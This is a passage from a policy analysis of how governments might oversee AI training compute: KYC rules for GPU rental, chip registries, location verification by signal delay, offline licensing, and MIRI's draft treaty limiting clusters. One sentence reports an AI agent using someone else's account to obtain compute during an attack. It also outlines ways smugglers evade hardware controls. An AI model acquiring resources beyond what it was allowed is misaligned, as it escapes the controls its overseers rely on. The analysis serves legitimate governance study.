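Consent rules protect the owners of the machines used for training, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm are not among those owners. Contributors who read and accept an accurate notice have satisfied every rule discussed here, regardless of what the finished model can do.

An accurate consent notice would help the authorities by identifying the organiser and describing the model. A contributor who had accepted it could not easily claim ignorance if the training turned out to be illegal. These benefits depend on some other law restricting the training, though, and an organiser who expected trouble could write a vague notice or recruit only people who would not report it.

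In a permissionless network, it may be unclear who has to give the notice. A practical test is who can put new code on members' machines. If a company can send automatic updates, it can change what those machines do, so a regulator can hold it responsible even if it calls the network decentralised. Pluralis, for example, was clearly the operator of the Agora run.

Suppose instead that no one can send updates and members have to install each new version themselves. Nobody can switch their computers to a different purpose without their help, which protects them fairly well. But if the model is dangerous, there may be no operator that a court can order to stop, and the authorities would then have to pressure developers, hosting companies or the members themselves.

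A marketplace does have an operator, but the customer chooses the work, and the operator and the GPU's owner may not know who the customer is or what the model is for. This can happen even if the owner knowingly agreed to rent out the GPU for AI training and the marketplace keeps the job safely away from the owner's files.

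## The case for identity checks on rented computing power

A company that rents out GPUs deals with its customers before any training starts, so it is well placed to identify them. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require it to do so, to keep records, and to report certain customers or very large training jobs to the government. Banks already follow similar rules, which are meant to make money laundering harder.

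Supporters see a clear advantage in identity checks over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad. Providers also know which chips each customer uses and for how many hours, because they bill for that use.

### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed the first full version of the idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme would mainly cover cloud companies with enough AI chips for a single customer to exceed a set amount of computation. They suggested starting with roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, and reviewing the threshold regularly. Only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. They left room to include firms that train on their own chips,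 which a check on renters would miss.

The identity check resembles the one a business goes through to open a bank account. The customer would supply proof of incorporation, a registered address and a list of directors. The provider would also collect the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners, meaning people who substantially control the company or own at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to.

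To decide when a check is due, the provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and keep a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access. The provider would report only customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government, not everyone who reached the threshold. High-risk customers might be on a sanctions list, have strong ties to a country of concern, have unclear funding, or want far more computing power than the leading models of the day needed.

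The provider would see the number and type of chips, the connections between them and the hours used. It would not look at the customer's code or data, and some cloud services make that technically impossible. The provider cannot always tell from the usage figures whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. The figures also include trial runs, which can bring a project's total to two to four times the computation in the final run. A customer could therefore pass the threshold without training a model of that size, but the only harm would be an unnecessary check. It would be more serious if a customer described a training job as something else, and Egan and Heim concede that providers would find such statements difficult to verify.

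They also want providers to confirm that each account belongs to a real legal entity, so that an AI agent cannot rent computing power for itself. A check at sign-up would do little to stop an agent that uses somebody else's account, as OpenAI's agent did during the Hugging Face attack.

### Attempts to make it law

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, proposed a rule that would have required less of each customer but covered far more customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered rented computing in general, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Every US provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP addresses, which identify the customer's internet connections. Providers would have had to verify the identities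 of foreign customers only, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used. Foreign companies that resold the service would have had to run the same checks or lose access to it.

Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce planned to set the technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, in a later notice. Under the proposed definition of knowledge, a provider would have counted as knowing the facts if it wilfully avoided them or knew they were highly probable. The report would have had to include at least the customer's details and the existence of the training run, but from these the government would have learned little about the model itself.

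Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The AI-training reports were based on Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked, but the identity checks for foreign customers are based mainly on an order President Trump signed at the end of his first term, so a later rule could still include those checks.

Commerce took a narrower approach in its guidance of 13 May 2025 on AI training. It warned that a company might need a licence to export advanced chips to a cloud provider, or to support AI training, if the company knew that the training was for a party headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country and that the model would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Commerce was explaining how existing export rules applied, and it created no general duty to identify customers.

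A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore often rent one abroad for civilian work. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bureau did not regard cloud services as exports at the time. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access", defined as a foreign person's access over a network to an item under US export jurisdiction from a different location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers negligent as well as deliberate access, though the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability. The bill sets no compute threshold and lists no identity documents, but it would give Commerce the power to write rules on both.

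The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two senators had already introduced their own version (Senator Dave McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House bill went to the Senate banking committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers want to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill.

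Without waiting for the Senate, Commerce issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule took effect immediately, but Mint describes it as an interim final rule, which means Commerce may still revise it. This is the closest the United States has come to a KYC duty for computing power. However, the duty depends on where the customer comes from, not on the size of the training run, so it would not apply to an American company that rented GPUs in Texas to train a dangerous model.

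### A cloud company, a gaming marketplace and a token network

The 2024 proposal never became binding, but its definitions are detailed enough to show whom a KYC law might cover. It defines an IaaS product as any service that provides processing, storage, networks or similar resources on which customers can run software they choose. Any US person of any size who offers such a product is a provider, including US resellers.

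Amazon's cloud business is plainly a provider. It signs the contract with the customer, so it would perform the check. If an American company leased servers from Amazon and rented them to others, that company would have to check its own customers, though it could agree with Amazon to use Amazon's procedures. Amazon is one of the companies Egan and Heim had in mind.

Salad, the marketplace in Utah, would probably be a provider too. Its customers rent machines through Salad and run their own software on them, so Salad would have to identify them. The owner of a gaming PC deals with Salad, not the customer, so it is natural to see the owner as a hardware supplier, like a landlord who lets a building to a data-centre company.

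The proposal does not rule out a stricter reading, in which each American gamer offers computing power and Salad resells it. Both would then be providers, and the gamer would have to keep a written identification programme and certify it annually, or face civil or criminal penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that providers would spend an average of 274 hours learning about the rule and setting up and running such a programme, which is too much work for someone renting out one graphics card. Commerce could prevent this by stating that people who supply machines only through a marketplace are not providers, as long as the marketplace checks the customers.

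A regulator could more plausibly argue that a GPU's owner is offering the service on a marketplace such as Golem, where owners set their own prices. The argument is also more plausible if the marketplace's operator is foreign, because an American owner may then be the only US person involved in the rental.

A high threshold would avoid most of these problems. Salad lists 60,000 cards as active each day. Even if each card could sustain 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is optimistic for a mixture of gaming hardware, a customer who rented all of them would need about 11 weeks to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a gaming marketplace would almost never have to carry out the full check.

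Covenant AI's training run on Bittensor, the token-based network, does not fit the definitions well. Participants ran software that the project specified, and the network rewarded them in tokens. Nobody opened an account to run a program of their own choosing, so the participants were probably not offering IaaS. Covenant AI was receiving computing power, so it was not offering IaaS either. The rule would therefore not have required the participants or Covenant AI to identify anyone.

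Some companies that provided services for the run would still have had duties. Any foreign participant who rented GPUs from a US cloud company would have gone through that company's identity check. Cloudflare, which stored the model updates, would probably have counted as a provider too, since the proposed definition covers content delivery networks and similar services. But these companies might not have known that their customers were helping to train a shared model.

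The result changes if a token network lets anyone submit any job, because the machine owners are then offering general computing power. If the network has no operator, each American owner might have to check the customer's identity while knowing only a cryptocurrency address. An owner who wanted to obey the law would then have to leave the network.

The Remote Access Security Act does not depend on who counts as a provider. A foreign developer who runs a job on an American's graphics card arguably has remote access to it, and the bill's penalties extend to people who provide such access. Home GPU owners could therefore become regulated suppliers, but only if the bill passed and Commerce then wrote a rule covering their cards. It is less clear whether a volunteer gives a foreign project "access" by downloading and running its software. The November 2026 rule concerns data centres, so it presumably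 does not apply to gamers' homes abroad.

### Splitting a job among providers

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers have tried to avoid these reports by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones across several accounts or days, which is called structuring and is itself a crime. Compute structuring means splitting up a large training run in a similar way. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes this much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

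A provider can look for accounts on its own service that belong to the same customer, and many probably already do so to enforce their terms of service. But it cannot see what that customer rents from other providers. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers share information, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. But competitors who exchange customer information may break antitrust law. US authorities said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Egan and Heim want similar guidance for computing power.

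Providers could instead send their reports to one government office, as banks do, which would combine them. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would go a small way towards this by letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that profits from a suspicious customer would have little reason to volunteer, so requiring reports would work better. The history of banking suggests that the requirement would also need enforcement. Few banks complied with their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them, and reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

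Information-sharing also fails if the same customer appears under several names. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would make shell companies less useful, but the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers KYC technically straightforward for a single provider and thinks the difficulty is coordination between providers. Kryś and colleagues think work on such schemes is too slow to keep up with the risk.

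A high threshold makes the coordination problem worse. If providers verify only the largest customers, they have no reliable identities to compare across the small accounts that someone might use to split up a job. Egan and Heim suggest combining light checks on everyone with full checks near the threshold. This would make split jobs easier to find but give up much of the privacy that a high threshold protects.

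### Privacy, cost and small accounts

Light checks would mostly affect harmless customers. The 2024 proposal required providers to collect details from Americans as well, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking. A dissident or a researcher on a sensitive subject might reasonably object to a company holding records that link their payments and internet connections to their work, and such records can leak. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to limit the intrusion by leaving out national identity numbers and restricting which staff could see the files. Egan and Heim would demand much more personal information but from far fewer people, since a student who rented a few GPUs would never reach their threshold.

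The bureau estimated that its proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because the bureau did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It estimated that identifying and verifying a customer and recording the result would take 20 minutes. That is trivial for a contract worth millions, but on a gaming marketplace the staff time could cost more than a small customer spends. Automation would reduce the expense. Companies responding to an earlier consultation also warned that foreign customers might move to providers in other countries. Egan and Heim share this concern, so they want allied governments to adopt similar rules.

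The bureau refused to exempt small companies as a group, arguing that attackers could use them to reach the wider network. It did propose letting Commerce exempt a provider, or a particular type of account, that followed good practice in preventing abuse. Commerce could use such a power to exempt accounts that rent only a few consumer GPUs, if the marketplace adds up the GPUs rented by accounts with the same owner or payment method. Most students and hobbyists would then avoid the check, and a customer could not escape it by opening more accounts on the same marketplace.

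Full checks on the largest rentals are easy to defend because they affect few customers and cost little compared with the contract. Extending them to every small account is harder to justify while providers have no working system for comparing what they find. Checks on rental customers also don't cover volunteers who train a model together on GPUs they already own.

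## The case for controls built into chips

A control built into a GPU would apply to people who own their cards as well as to people who rent them. Supporters consider hardware the firmest point of control because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas anyone can copy software or switch cloud providers. In 2023, according to Ansari, three firms (TSMC, Samsung and Intel) dominated the manufacture of advanced processors, and fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below the 14-nanometre scale. If the designers and factories added a control, every new chip would have it, wherever it ended up.

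Inspectors can also easily count the chips in a rack, whereas regulators who want to know how much computation went into a model depend largely on what the developer reports. And a limit enforced by the chip can work even on a network that has no operator to apply it.

The argument depends on production staying concentrated, and Ansari thinks the period in which governments can rely on that is getting shorter. New controls would also do little about the cards already in people's computers.

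### Counting chips in a registry

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would give each chip a unique identifier and enter it in an official record. Every later owner would report a sale, a move to another site or the chip's destruction. Inspectors could then check the chips in a building against the record. They would question the last registered owner of any missing chip, and look for a smuggler if they found an unregistered chip.

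The record is only useful if inspectors can match it to the physical chip. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers already relabel GPUs before shipping them to China, so the identifier has to be inside the chip. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the H100 at the factory, and these can be used to verify the chip's identity. Researchers have also suggested using tiny random differences between chips as a fingerprint, but Ansari notes that this needs more work on security and feasibility.

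As of 2026, the parts of a chip registry exist, but no government appears to run a complete one. Analysts can use customs data to trace suspicious shipments, and Ansari considers a full registry a near-term engineering task. The proposals cover advanced data-centre chips, which manufacturers sell in bulk to a fairly small number of buyers. People buy gaming cards in shops and resell them privately, so a registry that included them would need reports from ordinary households. Even a complete registry would record only who holds a card, not whether it is running a game or training a model.

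### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification uses the speed of light to calculate the maximum distance between a chip and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows that the right chip answered. The random number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

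Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal had at most 10 milliseconds to reach the chip:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 2,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Suppose a company says its chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from it in 20 milliseconds. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would have taken at least 25 milliseconds by fibre. Using servers in several places narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

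A smuggler with a long-distance radio link could answer in time from somewhat farther away, because radio waves travel through air at almost the full speed of light. The 20-millisecond limit would then allow distances of up to 3,000 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen, so a careful verifier would require a faster answer from a closer server. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from a different machine near the server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

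This mechanism is the closest of the four to general use. Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated it on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Nvidia already has a related product called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, which sends GPU readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program became generally available in May 2026 and supports Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips, though only the two newest can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet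 Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses signal delays to help verify their locations.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not given a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what will happen to companies that refuse. The number of GPUs covered does not show how well the tool catches smugglers, because they have a strong reason not to install it.

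These controls were not designed for gaming cards. A home internet connection can add tens of milliseconds to each exchange, and every extra 20 milliseconds adds 2,000 kilometres to how far away the card could be. Many gaming PCs are also switched off for much of the day, so a missed check would be weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable permit to run at full speed. Ansari describes a version from RAND, a US research organisation. A licensing authority, which could be the manufacturer or a government, would issue a digital permit for a particular chip and sign it with a secret key. The chip would check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. With a valid permit, the chip would run normally until the permit expired, then drop to 1 per cent of its performance until the owner loaded a new one. The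 owner could transfer the permit from another computer, so the chip would never need an internet connection.

A permit could last for a set time or a set amount of computation. A computation limit would let a government cap how much training a chip could do, but the chip would need a reliable way to count its operations. The H100 already has counters that could do this. However, Nvidia built them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them easy to tamper with because the chip's firmware can access them.

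Petrie, a researcher cited by Ansari, has published a more secure design. It places 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. Each block generates a random number for every renewal, and the new permit must match it, so the owner cannot reuse an old permit. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use less than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, although each one is physically exposed on the chip.

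Another design puts a single supervising processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone broke in, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. An enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of separate blocks, but an attacker who defeated the supervising processor would defeat the whole system. The processor might also slow the chip down, because all data going in and out of the chip would have to pass through it.

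There is no working prototype of a permit system that could withstand a determined government. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra features in processors they already own. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls of this kind, and then another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the controls between 2032 and 2034.

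These designs are for data-centre AI chips. On a gaming card, a simple counter would count the operations used in games as well as those used in training, so gamers would need permits too.

### Fast links only within a fixed set

The "fixed set" avoids this problem by limiting the connections between chips instead of the chips themselves. The manufacturer or a regulator would approve a group of chips, called a pod, to exchange data at full speed. Each chip would recognise the others in its pod and communicate slowly with all the rest. Companies could still run small groups of chips without permission, but they would need approval to connect thousands into a training cluster.

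Limiting how fast a chip can exchange data with other GPUs appeals to people who want to leave gamers alone, because a single gaming card does not need a fast link to other GPUs. Nvidia removed its high-speed connector, NVLink, from GeForce cards with the RTX 40 series in 2022. Someone with one card could play games, edit video or train a small model at full speed without registering the card, reporting its location or renewing a permit. The limit would still have to let the card exchange data quickly with the rest of its computer, because games depend on that.

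Low-communication training weakens the fixed set because it works over slow links. Ansari discusses a proposal, first raised in a US government request for comment, to limit communication outside a pod to less than one gigabyte per second. A good home connection of 500 megabits per second carries about one-sixteenth of that, so a volunteer network could stay well below the limit. Covenant AI's run would also have fitted the rule quite well, because each peer's GPUs could have formed a small pod with only slow links to the other pods.

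A much stricter limit might stop such networks, but it would also interfere with ordinary uses that send data to and from a GPU. Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would block the training of frontier models while still allowing legitimate scientific computing. Ansari also quotes Ramiah and colleagues, who warn that the idea's long-term usefulness is "increasingly questionable" as distributed training improves.

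The fixed set is still only a design for data-centre chips, and no chip enforces it. But after US export rules restricted chips with very fast connections in 2022, Nvidia made and sold the H800 for China, with less than half the H100's NVLink speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. This shows that engineers can work around a moderate limit, but the H800's links were still hundreds of times faster than the proposed limit of one gigabyte per second.

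### Earlier restrictions on consumer hardware

Nvidia has already tried to stop people from using gaming cards for a particular kind of work. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Nvidia hoped that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within three weeks, the company itself accidentally released a test driver without the limiter. (A driver is the software that lets a computer use the card.)

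Nvidia began selling cards with a revised limiter that May. By August, a mining program could reach about 70 per cent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the cards. Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using GPUs. The revised version worked as intended for about three months and had some effect for a year, against people who could earn money by breaking it.

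A limiter for AI training might be even harder to maintain than the one for Ethereum mining. Mining uses memory in a distinctive way, whereas many games sharpen their images with the same kind of multiplication that AI training uses. However, the mining limiter relied partly on replaceable software, and a permit check built into the chip's circuits would be harder to remove.

Sony went further by removing a feature from machines it had already sold. The PlayStation 3 originally let owners install Linux, an alternative operating system. PS3GRID, a BOINC project, used Linux to run molecular simulations on the consoles, and the US Air Force connected about 1,760 of them to build a cheap supercomputer. In April 2010, after a hacker reported breaking the console's security, Sony released an update that removed the Linux option. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online gaming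 service.

The Air Force did not need that service, so it could keep its consoles as they were, but it could no longer buy new ones to replace those that failed. The update did not affect Folding@home, which ran on the PlayStation as an ordinary application until 2012. Sony could therefore pressure people who used their consoles for gaming, but not those who used them only for computing. Volunteers could likewise keep an old Nvidia driver if a new one blocked AI training, as long as their software still worked with the old one.

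In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow, which objected to Sony's removal of Linux, showed that Sony had signed its software with the same number each time, when the number should have been random. The group could therefore calculate the secret signing key, which let hackers sign their own programs. If a licensing authority made the same mistake, anyone could forge permits.

A 2017 Nvidia licence clause barred the use of GeForce cards in data centres, except for cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia said at the time that it did not intend to stop researchers who used the cards on a smaller scale. The cards work just as well in a server rack, so Nvidia must find violations and decide whether to act on them.

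Export controls have had a stronger effect on the cards themselves. The US rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. They cover chips not meant for data centres if they score at least 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, which gives it a score of roughly 5,300. The rules allowed companies to export a few high-end gaming chips after notifying the government, but Nvidia instead made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

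Nvidia restricted AI performance more selectively in the RTX 5090 D than in its predecessor. The card had the same number of processing cores as the ordinary RTX 5090, but Nvidia's published figure for its AI speed was 29 per cent lower. So a manufacturer can sell a gaming card with reduced AI performance when a government gives it a reason to. Buyers in the United States could still get the faster card, and neither version restricted which models its owner could help train.

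### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make US companies verify that advanced chips sent abroad had not been diverted to countries such as China. When senators introduced it in May 2025, it gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

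The act was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the act in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, and congressional leaders had not released its final text. Eastland's sources said the act had changed very little in the negotiations.

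Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June 2026, is the most detailed recent version. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad. A company could use signal delays, arrange regular inspections, or have a reliable US company that controls the chips certify that none are missing, so the mechanism does not have to be a function of the chip. Commerce could require companies to report when they cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when they find signs of tampering.

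The amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, in effect a registry of exported chips, and require companies to supply the information. Commerce would study stronger mechanisms within two years and could require them later. It could waive the requirements if they put US companies at an undue disadvantage, but would have to notify Congress first.

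Huizenga's amendment does not cover ordinary gaming cards. The original House bill, according to the summary site CongressDocket, defined covered products by their export classifications, which would probably have included the RTX 4090. The amendment excludes chips, and products containing them, that companies do not design or market for data centres. The mention of products matters because Nvidia uses the same basic chip in the RTX 4090 and some data-centre cards. Nvidia could also cite its own licence clause as evidence that GeForce cards are not for data centres.

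A separate clause exempts any chip inside the United States from the act. American volunteers could therefore train a model together on data-centre GPUs without triggering it. If a peer in an allied country joined with eight newly imported B200s, those chips would need a security mechanism, but they would pass the check if they were where they were supposed to be. The act is meant to catch smuggling and places no limit on what a lawful owner computes.

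### Nvidia's objection to built-in switches

In August 2025, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued that chips should not contain "kill switches", which would let someone disable them remotely. He wrote that a kill switch would be a weakness that the owner could not remove and that hackers or hostile governments would try to exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a US government device from the 1990s that encrypted calls but gave officials a way to decrypt them. Researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip, and hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

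The objection also applies to location tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that American companies and the US military use the same chips that exporters send abroad. An attacker who broke the tracking system might learn where sensitive computers are, and might be able to disable them. The Center was responding to the original Senate bill, which directed officials to study "methods to modify the functionality" of certain chips.

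Supporters reply that a chip can prove its location without giving anyone a way to turn it off. Huizenga's amendment reflects this distinction by stating that the act does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, hardware changes for location checks, or anything that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban, because Commerce could still try to use its other powers. According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia had said that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. That claim is harder to defend now that Nvidia is making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, though reading data from a GPU is very different from disabling it.

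Reber's argument is much stronger against offline licensing, because a permit system has to be able to slow a chip down. No one could send an "off" command to a chip that never goes online, but the licensing authority could get the same result by refusing to renew its permit. Petrie and colleagues would make that power harder to abuse by requiring several governments to approve important decisions. They also recommend publishing the security processor's design so that outsiders can look for flaws. Ansari thinks many countries would still refuse to depend on permits that a foreign authority could withhold. No one has yet worked out in detail how governments would share control of the permits.

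## The case for an international limit with registered clusters

Most of the controls described so far identify who holds or rents computing power. The strictest proposal would limit what anyone in any country may train with it, because a sufficiently capable AI might kill everyone. If that is right, it matters little who trains the model or where, so a rule that stopped the largest companies but missed a hidden network would not prevent the disaster.

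Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty. They use "artificial superintelligence" to mean AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a figure many experts find plausible, is far more risk than governments tolerate from any other technology. They want to halt progress until researchers know how to make such a system safe, which could take decades.

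The limit has to cover hardware outside the big data centres because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters also become worth monitoring. Anyone who accepts that there is a serious risk of catastrophe will find it hard to justify exempting a network just because its machines are in different buildings, though someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will find such a treaty too burdensome.

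### What the draft would prohibit

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. This limit would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

For post-training, which includes fine-tuning, the limit is 10²³ FLOP. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those weights, but they could forbid anyone from substantially improving the models. This would close the gap that the EU's rules leave for modified models.

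Anyone could train below 10²² FLOP without permission, but training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation before starting. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, on site. The developer could use only methods on an official list. An international technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

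The draft also restricts research, including research on decentralised training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Some of the work behind the Pluralis and Covenant AI runs might fall into this category, but both groups have already published descriptions of their methods, and a ban on new research would not undo that.

### When separate homes count as one cluster

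Governments would have to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between the machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Separate homes linked by the internet can therefore count as one cluster, however slow their connections. A hundred gaming PCs in separate homes would be exempt while their owners played games. The PCs would become a covered cluster if the owners began training a model together and the machines had more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s. The draft requires such clusters to be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A network of homes could not realistically comply, so the draft would effectively prohibit it, even if its training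 run stayed below 10²² FLOP. The wording refers to workloads in general, so it might also cover a large protein-folding network.

The draft's definition of AI chips includes GPUs, with no exception for gaming cards. It may also cover other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Households are exempt because of the size limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them match roughly 48 to 160 home computers. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor consumer computers. They doubt that it is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

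Their definition makes this hard to avoid. An inspector can identify a cluster in one room by counting the chips, but computers in scattered homes form a cluster only because of what they are doing. To apply the rule, a government would need to find out what people are running. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem. The original draft already prohibited secret distributed training, but if the authorities found one small site, its operator could deny that it was part of anything larger.

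### Finding the chips that already exist

Each government would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the owners' electricity.

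An appendix to the draft gives a slower but more realistic timetable than the 120 days in the treaty text. Governments would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have until the end of the second year to find the rest. Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 H100s but are little use for finding one with 100. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, undercover operations and monitoring of the black market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

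Owners of a single H100-equivalent would never have to register it. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch for people combining loose chips into a covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring only sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so someone could buy gaming cards a few at a time without attracting attention.

### Why the limit is 16 H100s

The cluster limit is meant to make a prohibited run too slow on unregistered hardware. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its speed on the more precise 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that training uses half of this capacity:

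16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

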